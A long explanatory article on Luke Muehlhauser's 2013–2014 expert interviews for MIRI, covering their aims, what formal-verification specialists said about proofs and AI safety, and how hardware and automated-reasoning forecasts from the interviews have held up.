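# Luke Muehlhauser's expert interviews for MIRI, 2013–2014: aims, results and end

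## What the interviews were and what they were meant to do

Between July 2013 and the end of 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published about 70 interviews with specialists in fields from chip design to biosecurity. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, conducted most of them. MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. It worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, and in the long term it hoped for what it called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI that stably keeps humane values. Few of the people Muehlhauser interviewed worked on that problem. Most answered questions about their own subjects, and MIRI wanted to know what those subjects implied for its plans, for instance whether mathematical proof can make software safe, or how long computers will keep getting cheaper.

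Muehlhauser had been interviewing people for years before the MIRI series. In a question-and-answer piece published by MIRI (2011) just after it hired him as a researcher, he described studying psychology at university, finding that he learned faster on his own, and hosting a podcast with philosophers and scientists. The podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, covered the philosophy of religion and metaethics, the study of what moral terms mean. A blogger recommended it in Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010), complaining about the sound quality but finding the discussions deeper than those on most podcasts. Muehlhauser was running the institute by January 2012, when Danaylov introduced him to listeners of another podcast in *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012).

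That same month he began a set of written debates on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of task. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) started from a list of claims the two participants shared, as did *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) in April. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) soon reached points on which the two disagreed. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, gave four reasons against slowing research on AI capabilities. Muehlhauser answered each one, and they stopped after thirteen days with neither persuaded. Muehlhauser argued his own side in these debates, whereas he mostly asked the questions in the series that began in 2013.

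### A cheap exception to a new policy

The interviews were broadly a form of public outreach, and they started three months after MIRI had decided to do less of it. In April 2013, after a winter of planning with more than twenty outside advisers, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back outreach and prioritise the mathematics of Friendly AI in its research. It doubted that more outreach would add much. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were also taking up the subject, with a prestige MIRI could not match.

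MIRI used "expository research" for work that explains clearly what insiders already know but have not written up, and "strategic research" for work on how the future of AI is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. It decided to spend little on exposition in 2013, because a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were already on the way. It still thought strategic research was valuable if the quality was high, but hard to buy, because very few people had the knowledge to do it and newcomers could not easily catch up when so much of the existing analysis was unwritten. Outsiders could contribute more easily to mathematics, since a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about why it matters. MIRI could point to a draft result on which Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented within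 hours. Strategic research kept a minority of the budget, including nearly all the working time of one staff researcher, Carl Shulman.

MIRI kept doing interviews despite this, and then did more of them, because they took so little staff time. In his February 2014 review of the year for MIRI, Muehlhauser reported that each interview had taken "only a few hours of staff time". A typical short analysis post had taken 5 to 25 person-hours, and a typical in-depth one 10 to 60. If "a few" means four, the sixteen interviews of 2013 together took about as much staff time as one in-depth post at the top of the range.

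That comparison makes the interviews look somewhat more efficient than they were. The hours are Muehlhauser's own rough figures, and they count only the time of MIRI's staff. The guests supplied most of the words. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect at Georgia Tech, gave a first answer of more than a thousand words. An in-depth post might also weigh a whole literature on a question, while an interview gives one specialist's view. Muehlhauser claimed only that interviews were a highly efficient way to reach *some* of his goals.

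### Five goals

The same review states those goals, which applied to all of the year's strategic and expository output, including papers and blog posts. Muehlhauser gave them as his own, noting that MIRI's staff disagreed about the value and purpose of this work. He wrote them down after the first sixteen interviews had appeared, so they are partly a reconstruction.

Muehlhauser's first goal was to test MIRI's assumptions and understand people who might disagree with it. His examples were an interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett about secure and reliable systems, a post on how well people can plan decades ahead, and a post on how well policy-makers would handle AGI. His second goal was to learn things that could guide action on Friendly AI and on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. For this he named two interviews, one with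 Esmaeilzadeh about dark silicon, the part of a chip that must stay switched off at any moment because of power limits, and one with Josef Urban about using machine learning in automated reasoning, where computers search for proofs.

A third goal was to make it easier for other researchers to contribute, by doing the first small piece of work on a question or by explaining how somebody could study it further. Muehlhauser's examples of this are all papers and posts. The interviews did much more for the fourth goal, which was to build relationships with researchers who might one day help. His example there was "many of the interviews". The last goal was to explain some of the reasoning behind MIRI's typical views, as the philosopher Nick Beckstead's interview on the importance of the far future did. Muehlhauser added in a note that some of the work doubled as general outreach, and mentioned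 a popular interview with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT.

These aims partly conflict. Someone who already shares most of MIRI's outlook may explain part of it well but is a poor choice for testing it. An interviewer who hopes to work with a guest later also has some reason not to press too hard. The 2013 guests included both people with ties to MIRI and people whose work gave them no stake in its views. James Miller, the economist who opened the series, was a research adviser to MIRI. Benja Fallenstein, interviewed on a problem in the mathematics of self-modifying AI, had attended MIRI's workshops and joined its staff in April 2014. Morrisett and Esmaeilzadeh came from unconnected fields, so their agreement or disagreement could count for more.

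### How an interview went

Muehlhauser tended to interview people who had already published on a question MIRI cared about, and he prepared by reading their work. *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (Muehlhauser 2013) began with a book chapter in which Miller imagined a firm trying to build AGI. The firm might fail, make its investors rich, or set off a change so drastic that money loses its value. Miller argued that a self-interested investor can ignore the last case, since no other investment would have done better in it. A firm might therefore attract more money by switching to a plan in which failure destroys everyone, so long as the chance of making its investors rich stays the same.

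Muehlhauser objected that investors are not helpless, because they can decline to fund the project. Miller answered that one investor's refusal makes almost no difference when others will step in. Muehlhauser then raised a criticism from the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had asked beforehand to clarify it for quotation. Hanson expected an industry of many firms that each added a little, while Miller assumed that one firm would remake the world overnight. Miller conceded that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who thinks such a sudden change unlikely enough. Muehlhauser added his own thought on how to combine conflicting historical comparisons, then asked what Miller was working on next. He had raised two real objections in four turns, more than in many of the later interviews.

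*Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is a gentler interview. Muehlhauser asked six questions, several of them based on Esmaeilzadeh's papers, and let him answer at length without interruption. He did ask whether people in the industry rejected the analysis. Because Esmaeilzadeh's predictions all carried the condition "unless there is a breakthrough", he also asked how likely a breakthrough was. Esmaeilzadeh gave no probability, and Muehlhauser did not press him for one. His manner with Aaronson seems to have been similar. In *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress*, Aaronson recalled that Muehlhauser had "prodded me to expand on certain comments" in an earlier essay.

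By 2014 Muehlhauser was asking more pointed questions about uncertainty and referring back to earlier interviews. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he returned to a project he had already covered with Morrisett. He asked Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, for something like betting odds on a system's security, and raised the doubts of unnamed sceptics. He also asked what others in the field would be likely to say. Pierce polled some friends to find out, which gave MIRI a small, unscientific sample instead of one opinion.

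Muehlhauser's most persistent questioning is in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser 2014). DeBenedictis worked at Sandia, a US Department of Energy laboratory. Muehlhauser opened by asking whether DeBenedictis disagreed with an earlier guest, Mike Frank, and later challenged two of his statements about the history of computing, once citing a National Academies report against him. He finished by asking for forecasts for 2030, preferably as 70% confidence intervals, meaning ranges DeBenedictis thought 70% likely to contain the true figure. DeBenedictis gave numbers but no intervals. Some guests worked at institutions that had a say in what they published, and Sandia released this interview under its own document number.

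### Numbers and guests

MIRI published 16 of these interviews between July and December 2013, which Muehlhauser calculated as 2.66 a month, and he set a target of at least four a month for 2014. MIRI reported a total of 54 for 2014, an average of 4.5 a month, but the pace was uneven. Muehlhauser announced more than half of the 54 in three newsletters, with nine early in the year, another nine in April and twelve in May. MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority from the middle of the year, and nearly all the later ones had begun before then.

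The subjects ranged widely. A rough grouping, with a few names for each field:

| Field | Some of the guests |
|---|---|
| AI and cognitive architectures | Paul Rosenbloom, Ben Goertzel, Laurent Orseau, Kristinn Thórisson |
| Verification and safety-critical systems | Greg Morrisett, Benjamin Pierce, Gerwin Klein, Kathleen Fisher, André Platzer, John Ridgway |
| Computing hardware | Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, Mike Frank, Erik DeBenedictis |
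| Mathematics, physics and philosophy | Scott Aaronson, John Baez, Nik Weaver, Max Tegmark |
| Forecasting and futures | Robin Hanson, Nick Beckstead, Anders Sandberg |
| Biosecurity | Markus Schmidt, Randall Larsen and Lynne Kidder |

Cognitive architectures are designs for a whole mind, with memory, learning and decision-making in one system. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design does what its written specification requires. The guests who worked in formal verification were an unusually strong group. According to MIRI, Fisher had joined DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a programme manager, and Klein led research on formal methods at Australia's national centre for information technology. Several other guests fit none of the table's rows, including the neuroanatomist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, interviewed in 2014, and a series of roboticists interviewed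 that spring. Nobody in the table worked mainly on training artificial neural networks, the approach behind today's leading AI systems.

About half of the sixteen people interviewed in 2013 spoke about AI itself. The nine interviews in the early 2014 newsletter focus more on engineering. Four cover ways to make software or AI systems dependable, and the others range from space colonisation to the American response to biological attack.

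MIRI also published strategy conversations, which were edited records of discussions in which critics examined MIRI's priorities or those of philanthropy. The roles were nearly the reverse of those in an expert interview. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a meeting in October 2013. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell began by admitting that he often complained about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. He made these complaints to two others at the meeting, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt met Muehlhauser again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published that discussion as "summarized and paraphrased", so the wording may not be either man's own.

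It is clear only for 2013 whether the totals include such conversations. Muehlhauser's count of sixteen excludes a recorded discussion of effective altruism, which he listed separately, and two very short interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher. It includes an ordinary interview with Karnofsky about transparent research. For 2014, MIRI gave a total of 54 without a list, and its blog filed interviews and strategy conversations together under "Conversations". Four strategy conversations appeared there that year: the October meeting, the one with Steinhardt, and two exchanges with Karnofsky, one of them by email. If MIRI counted these, only 50 of the 54 were expert interviews.

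## Testing an assumption: what verification experts said about proof and safety

At least eleven of the guests came from formal verification and related kinds of safety engineering, more than from any other technical field. MIRI hoped to prove things about an AI before anyone switched it on, and these guests had proved things about real software, so they could explain how much the method could establish.

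Muehlhauser had set out MIRI's position in an October 2013 blog post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He wrote that no proof can guarantee that a system is safe, because the specification may leave out something that matters and the proof may contain a mistake. He still treated proof as essential for Friendly AI. With a proof, he wrote, the system might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Most cryptographers would accept that proofs have limits, but the claim that an unproved AI is bound to fail is much stronger, and Muehlhauser gave little argument for it in the main text.

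Muehlhauser gave some of the reasoning in a note, where he quoted a 2005 mailing-list comment by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's point was that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying axioms are consistent, whereas small, independent chances of failure accumulate. For example, if a self-improving AI rewrites itself ten thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent 99.9% chance of leaving its values intact, the chance that all ten thousand do so is about 1 in 22,000. Muehlhauser added that MIRI did not necessarily expect to verify a whole AGI, since it might be possible to build only the top layer of control in a way that allows proofs.

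### Rabin's encryption system

Muehlhauser's main example was an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The owner picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. To send a message *m*, anyone can square it, divide by *n* and transmit the remainder. The owner can recover *m* because knowing *p* and *q* makes such square roots easy to find.

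Rabin proved that anybody who can decrypt efficiently without the primes can also factor *n* efficiently. Suppose an attacker has a method for finding these square roots. The attacker picks a random number *x*, squares it, takes the remainder after dividing by *n*, and feeds that to the method. A typical remainder has four square roots, and there is no way to work out from the remainder which one the attacker started with. So about half the time the method returns a root *y* that is neither *x* nor −*x*. Then *n* divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*) without dividing either bracket alone, and the greatest common divisor of *x* − *y* and *n* is one of the secret primes.

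For example, let *n* be 77 and *x* be 10. The square of *x* is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, the difference from 10 is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.

The result assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. Mathematicians believed this but had not proved it, so Rabin's "provable security" was conditional. The system can also fail even if the assumption is true and the proof is correct. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. The attacker squares a known *x*, sends the owner the remainder after division by *n*, gets back a square root, and has an even chance of factoring *n*. Rabin's own argument uses the same steps, with the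 hypothetical method in place of the owner. His theorem was still true, but his formal requirements had not covered an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

Muehlhauser gave other cases of the same failure. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA by studying its error messages. Other attackers have measured the power a computer uses while it encrypts, which security proofs usually ignore. Proofs can also contain plain mistakes. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues broke it two years later. Its four-page proof had contained an error that nobody noticed. Muehlhauser expected the specification problem to be worse for Friendly AI than for encryption, because defining "friendliness" takes a good deal of philosophy, which people are bad at.

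### Redesign or repair

Muehlhauser tested these views early on with Greg Morrisett, then at Harvard, and quoted two of Morrisett's answers in his review of 2013 for MIRI. Morrisett agreed completely with the post and thought that "re-architecting and re-coding things will almost always lead to a win" for security, compared with adding protections afterwards.

Morrisett and Benjamin Pierce both worked on SAFE, a DARPA-funded project to design a computer's hardware, operating system and programming language from scratch. In *CRASH/SAFE*, a set of slides about the project, Hrițcu counted forty people and listed verification as a secondary goal: "verify that it's secure (whatever that means)".

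Pierce told Muehlhauser that the team had hoped to verify the running code of the whole operating system, but it was too big and changed too fast for a small verification group. So they proved properties of simplified models and tested larger parts of the system on many random inputs. Their best proof showed that, on a simplified version of the hardware, a program's secret inputs could not influence its public outputs.

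When Muehlhauser asked for betting odds, Pierce offered a scale instead. He gave a well-engineered but unverified system a 1, a fully verified operating system an 8, and a finished SAFE perhaps a 4. He stopped at 8 because every proof depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware behaves correctly, and an attacker with a hair dryer and access to the processor could make it misbehave. The scores were gut feelings on a scale without units, so an 8 does not mean an eighth as many break-ins as a 1.

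Muehlhauser then raised the sceptics' objection that most security holes come from dangers nobody thought to specify. Pierce accepted that a proof would not catch those, but he thought much of the benefit came earlier, from writing the specification. His example was Unison, a file-synchronisation program he had helped to write. Its specification required every file to be either fully updated or untouched at the end of a run. Because a run can end at any moment, if the network drops or a machine restarts, the rule had to hold all the time. The programmers therefore had to add safeguards throughout the code, and Pierce doubted that anyone could have found all the right places for them later. Most of the friends he polled agreed that securing a complex system after it is built is close to impossible. A few suggested exceptions, including the web server Apache and SELinux, a set of access controls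 for Linux.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein's team did what Pierce's could not and completed the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose microkernel, seL4, does what its specification requires. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that needs direct control of the hardware. Klein told MIRI that seL4 had about 10,000 lines of code, against a few million for Linux. The team kept it small by moving everything it could out of the kernel, including device drivers, file systems and networking. Once the team had proved that the code matched a simpler, more abstract description, it could prove further properties using only the description. Proving one of these, integrity, took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof.

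Klein also favoured designing for verification from the start. He thought better tools might make it affordable within five to ten years to verify code that wasn't designed for it, but he still advised against doing so because serious flaws would be found too late to change the design.

The work of Kathleen Fisher, whose interview MIRI published in January 2014, complicates this agreement a little. She had started DARPA's programme on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Brookings' *Pentagon Looks to Fix Pervasive Vulnerability in Drones* described as a four-year, $60 million effort. In *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, Fisher announced a "clean-slate" approach, in which software generates code together with a checkable proof. But one of the vehicles was an existing Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. According to Fisher (2022), in *Resilient, adaptable, and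 secure systems*, the engineers put seL4, a clean-slate kernel, underneath the helicopter's mission software and replaced only the security-critical parts. This looks like a partial exception to the rule that nobody can add security later, at least where a small verified part can isolate the rest.

Fisher's own claim for the results was fairly modest. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, she concluded that formal methods could make systems significantly more secure than the norm. AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* has a bolder headline, but it quotes her as claiming only that the systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks".

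### Getting the world right

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon worked on computers that control physical things, such as trains, aircraft and robots. A proof about such a system has to cover its motion as well as its program. His interview, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), has the best examples for both sides of the question. His tool KeYmaera had helped a colleague find two subtle flaws in a skull-surgery robot's controllers, which the developers had already built and checked to the field's best standards.

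Platzer called this verification, asking whether one has built the system right, and contrasted it with validation, asking whether one has built the right system. A story about a ground robot shows how the two interact. His group first proved the robot safe around stationary obstacles. When they let obstacles move freely, the proof failed, and they realised they needed a limit on an obstacle's speed. With that limit the proof succeeded, but the robot now avoided narrow doorways, which annoyed the researchers testing it. Platzer then realised that the robot was right, because something could race out from behind the door frame before the robot could see it. An unverified controller from elsewhere had been colliding with obstacles in simulation because its designers had treated corners as fixed and so had not allowed for this danger.

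Here a proof exposed a bad assumption about the world, which is more than Muehlhauser had claimed for proofs in his post. Platzer did not think this would always happen. If the model of the world is wrong, he said, the result is a "true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". He was helping to analyse ACAS X, a system to stop aircraft colliding. Its goal was hard to specify because, besides "no collisions", the designers had to say when an avoidance manoeuvre is unnecessary and how pilots respond. Even after years of skilled work had gone into the system, Platzer saw an "optimal" interim version that nobody would want.

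Muehlhauser raised the same point in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014). He asked what one could prove about a self-driving car to be more confident that it will never injure a pedestrian. Vassev, who worked on adaptive software at the University of Limerick, suggested properties to prove instead, such as that the car slows to 20 miles an hour near a school. He did not think anyone could yet formalise ethics or feelings. He also guessed that formal methods could help build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". Muehlhauser had asked how much verification adds to testing, but Vassev gave no figure for testing alone, so his estimate does not show the difference.

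### Systems that learn

All these proofs concerned software that people had designed. MIRI needed to know whether the methods could also work for an AI that learns or rewrites itself, and the specialists were much less encouraging about that.

Robert Constable of Cornell worked on "correct-by-construction" programming, in which the programmer writes the specification as a type, a description that a computer can check the program against. His example in *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (Muehlhauser, 2014) was splitting a number into primes. The type requires the program to take a whole number above 1 and return a list of primes with their powers, whose product is that number. A program that passes the check cannot return a list with any other product. For 24,750, the answer is 2 × 3² × 5³ × 11.

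A learning algorithm seldom has a specification like that. Constable said that people judge machine learning by how well it performs, and that correct-by-construction methods do not necessarily make sense for it. If a learned program had to translate a mathematical proof into English correctly, he would probably check the meaning of its output against the original mathematics rather than try to prove anything about the program.

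Klein also proposed working around the difficult component. His colleagues in HACMS were studying a design in which a complex controller drives the vehicle, while a simple one, with strong guarantees, monitors it and takes over if it leaves safe limits. A drone might then fly home or land. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a specialist in autonomous systems, suggested separating out the module that makes high-level decisions so that it could be verified on its own. His proposal is the closest to what MIRI had in mind for an AGI, and Muehlhauser had cited his work in the October post.

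Klein's backup controller is little help against an AI that is cleverer than its designers, because there may be no simple test for when the AI has left safe limits. Klein went further, saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people. That comes close to saying that MIRI's project is impossible. A possible reply for MIRI was that one can prove a chess program only ever makes legal moves without being able to predict any of them, and Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the world. Klein allowed that a system doing its own reasoning could be safe if the reasoning were sound and people could explore its consequences, though he called such systems closer to science fiction than reality. Muehlhauser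 did not follow this up and next asked about promising research for the coming decade.

Muehlhauser asked Klein to imagine verifying programs 10,000 times bigger than seL4, or about 100 million lines. Klein himself hoped to reach "the next order of magnitude", which meant programs ten times bigger.

### How strong the test was

Muehlhauser wrote in February 2014 that work of this kind had "weakly confirmed" some of MIRI's assumptions, citing the Morrisett interview as his example. He was right to be cautious. Most of the other interviews came later, and they add less than their number suggests.

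The strength of an expert's answer as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 95% of verification specialists would recommend designing for security from the start if that were the best policy, and 80% would recommend it even if it were not. These figures are invented, but people tend to believe in the method they have spent a career on. One specialist's recommendation would then have a ratio of about 1.2, enough to raise someone's confidence from 50% to 54%. Further agreement adds less if the specialists are not independent, and these were not. Morrisett and Pierce shared a project. Klein and Platzer both worked in the programme Fisher had run, and Fisher said in *Professor Kathleen Fisher* (Iskander 2018) that seL4 was one of the two projects that had inspired the programme.

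The experts' admissions are better evidence, because they had every reason to present their methods well. Pierce's team abandoned its main proof. Constable would not apply his own technique to a learning algorithm, and he expected no major industrial effort for ten years because the cost would stay too high. The interviews are therefore fairly convincing support for MIRI's modest claim that proofs help without guaranteeing safety. MIRI's bolder claim, that an advanced AI without a proof is certain to fail, hardly came up. Muehlhauser never asked Pierce, Klein, Platzer, Constable or Vassev about it. Morrisett endorsed a post that included the claim, though endorsing the post is not quite the same as defending the claim.

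Muehlhauser knew of a group of researchers who would have disagreed. He told Vassev that he saw two cultures among AI scientists. In one, developers build a working system by ordinary methods and try to make it safe near the end, and most of the machine-learning people he spoke to seemed to belong to it. The other included Fisher and others who worked on safety-critical systems, and almost all of Muehlhauser's verification guests came from it. A partial exception was Armando Tacchella, a researcher at Genoa who worked on both machine learning and automated reasoning (MIRI, *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, 2014).

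Critics were not hard to reach. In *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), GiveWell and a leading machine-learning researcher discussed how to improve AI safety research. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, later questioned traditional verification methods in comments to the Future of Life Institute and asked what "safe" should mean. MIRI heard doubts about formal proof from Steinhardt, but in a strategy conversation outside this series. Asking half a dozen people like these a blunt question would probably have tested the bold claim better than interviewing another verification expert.

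### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The idea still has serious supporters. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, whom MIRI interviewed in 2014, and Steve Omohundro argued that researchers had given up too early on understanding neural networks. They proposed to study what a trained network has learned, turn it into a formal description and reason about that description. This would avoid Constable's difficulty by replacing the learned program with one that people can prove things about. The proposal works only if researchers can extract such a description from a very large network.

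John Rushby, whom both Klein and Platzer had cited, is more doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argued that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that engineers also need to understand thoroughly how a system works. Engineers lack that understanding of machine learning, so the paper favours trusting the learned parts as little as possible and guarding them with simpler ones. Klein had given the same answer, using two controllers, a decade earlier. Platzer has tried to reduce the effort that analysis takes. A grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* describes the effort of analysing ACAS X as "non-negligible", worthwhile for a system used around the world but too much for most others.

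Fisher has remained one of the most prominent advocates of formal methods. By 2022 she directed a DARPA office, and she later led a cybersecurity initiative at the research organisation RAND. In *The Great Security Update* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, she discussed using formal methods to protect critical infrastructure from attackers equipped with AI. Verification is better suited to this task, because it only has to prove that ordinary software resists attack. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argued that it is much harder to prove that a program is no threat to anything else, because one must first write down all the ways its actions could harm the rest of the world.

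In 2014, the main obstacle to verifying conventional software was the cost of the proof, which matters less now that AI systems can write proofs. For advanced AI, the main difficulty still seems to be the specification and the model of the world it needs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made this an explicit research aim. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. In the full text, published by ARIA, he wrote that it will "eventually" be possible to model the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, and that people should start now. Fisher was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, and that August the agency moved Dalrymple's work into an area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

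## Learning facts about the future: two forecasts and their outcomes

Muehlhauser chose the interviews with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and Josef Urban as examples of ones that had taught MIRI something useful. Both men had made forecasts with numbers and rough dates, so the forecasts can be checked. Esmaeilzadeh predicted how fast computers would improve, which mattered to MIRI because cheaper computing would probably bring AGI sooner. Urban predicted how well computers would do mathematics.

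### Why shrinking transistors stopped saving power

Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that the price of a million instructions per second had fallen from about $5,000 in 1971 to about 4 cents in 2013. For most of that time, chipmakers followed a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974. Each new generation cut a transistor's dimensions and voltage by about 30%. This halved each transistor's area, so twice as many fitted on a chip, and each could switch 40% faster.

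The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it), the square of its voltage, and its speed. Under Dennard's rule these changed by factors of about 0.7, 0.5 and 1.4, which multiply to about a half. With twice as many transistors each using half the power, the chip used no more power than before.

The rule failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without the transistors leaking current. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that by then power limited every kind of computer, even high-end servers. If the voltage stays fixed and designers give up any increase in speed, each generation of transistors uses 0.7 times as much power per transistor as the last, but there are twice as many, so the chip needs 1.4 times the power. If the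 cooling system cannot remove the extra heat, about 30% of the transistors have to stay off after one generation and half after two, and this unpowered part of the chip is called dark silicon.

Chipmakers responded by putting several slower processors, called cores, on one chip. According to Esmaeilzadeh, many people expected chips with thousands of cores. He and his colleagues calculated how much ten years of adding cores could speed up software that can divide its work among them. Performance would rise by a factor of 7.9 (23% a year) on optimistic assumptions and 3.7 (14% a year) on realistic ones. He added that more than half of a chip might be dark in less than a decade. Chipmakers might then stop shrinking transistors because it was no longer profitable, even if physics still allowed it.

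Esmaeilzadeh also put the gap between this projection and the industry's historical progress at "24x", which seems to be a difference rather than a ratio. Performance that doubles in each of five chip generations grows 32 times, and 32 minus the projected 7.9 is about 24. Chips would therefore end up about four times slower than the historical trend implies, not 24 times slower.

### Cores and accelerators since 2013

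Esmaeilzadeh was right to doubt that processors would have thousands of cores. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) describes ordinary processors as having at most "dozens of cores". A chip with extra cores cannot power them all at once, and *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) describes this problem, known as dark silicon, as one that all chips had faced for a decade.

It is harder to say whether more than half of a chip is now dark, partly because designers can run a section slowly instead of switching it off. But his figure was moderate for its time. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) predicted that the same effect would "soon black out 99% of the chip". In *RETROSPECTIVE* (2023), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues looked back on their original paper at the invitation of the field's leading conference, which is a sign of the paper's influence but not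 of its accuracy.

The forecast was a poor guide to computing for AI. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argued that the dark-silicon paper had "prematurely declared the death of parallelism" by confusing a physical limit with Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law gives the speedup when only part of a job can be divided. If a share *f* of the work runs on *S* cores and the rest on one, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*). With 1,000 cores, a job that is 95% divisible runs about 20 times faster, and one that is 99.9% divisible runs about 500 times faster. The criticism seems partly unfair, because both of Esmaeilzadeh's figures already assumed parallel workloads and his main concern was power. But neural networks are an extreme case, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided almost perfectly.

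When Muehlhauser asked how the industry might keep up its historical pace, Esmaeilzadeh suggested specialised chips called accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs). By Nvidia's published figures, its top accelerator of late 2013, the K40, could do about 4.3 trillion calculations a second. The H100 of 2022 could do about 990 trillion, using three times the power. That is a gain of about 230 times in nine years, compared with the 7.9 times Esmaeilzadeh had thought possible for general-purpose chips in ten years.

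The comparison overstates the H100's advantage, because the H100 reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers and the K40 used 32-bit ones. But using less precise numbers also resembles something Esmaeilzadeh had recommended and researched, "approximate computing", which saves time and energy by accepting small errors in tasks that can tolerate them. His forecast about adding cores was broadly right, but anyone who used it to predict the computing power available for AI would have been too low by a factor of perhaps thirty.

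### A second and third opinion on hardware

Muehlhauser discussed the question further with Mike Frank, who worked on reversible computing. When an ordinary circuit discards information, it must release a little heat, on the order of *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature that is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A reversible circuit avoids releasing this heat by never discarding information. Frank thought such computers would probably be possible eventually but saw slow progress because the field lacked money and interested researchers.

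Erik DeBenedictis agreed, and told Muehlhauser he knew of no one with funding to work on it. He added that a logic operation in 2014 used about 50,000 *kT*, counting the wires, which left a great deal of room for improvement before the limit mattered. He expected dark silicon to hurt computations per dollar, because the electricity a computer used over its lifetime already cost about as much as the machine. But he listed ten kinds of advance that might each improve efficiency 10 to 100 times, and reckoned that together they could exceed the whole gain from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. This was generous, because several of the ten overlap; GPUs, for instance, appear under both software and accelerators.

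DeBenedictis expected a top supercomputer in 2030 to do 100 times more calculations per dollar than one in 2014, well short of the 1,024 times that ten doublings would give. But he thought an improvement of 1,000 times or more was possible for a machine specialised for AGI. These forecasts can't be checked for another four years, but the distinction between general and specialised machines was already more useful to MIRI than any of Esmaeilzadeh's numbers.

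He also gave a reason to distrust hardware forecasts in general. In 2005 the semiconductor industry's official roadmap projected that processors would run at 28.4 gigahertz in 2014, but they ran at 4. Esmaeilzadeh had used projections from the same roadmap.

### How a theorem prover learns from its own proofs

Josef Urban was a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he described teaching computers to prove statements from two large collections of formal mathematics, written in languages a computer can check. The collections were the Mizar library and Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Flyspeck had taken about 20 person-years.

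A prover works by combining known facts until it reaches the statement to be proved. If it starts with a whole library, there are far too many combinations to try, so it needs a short list of relevant facts. Urban's programs learned to make this list, a task called premise selection. One simple method is to find earlier theorems that resemble the new one, for instance because they use the same symbols, and select the facts used in their proofs.

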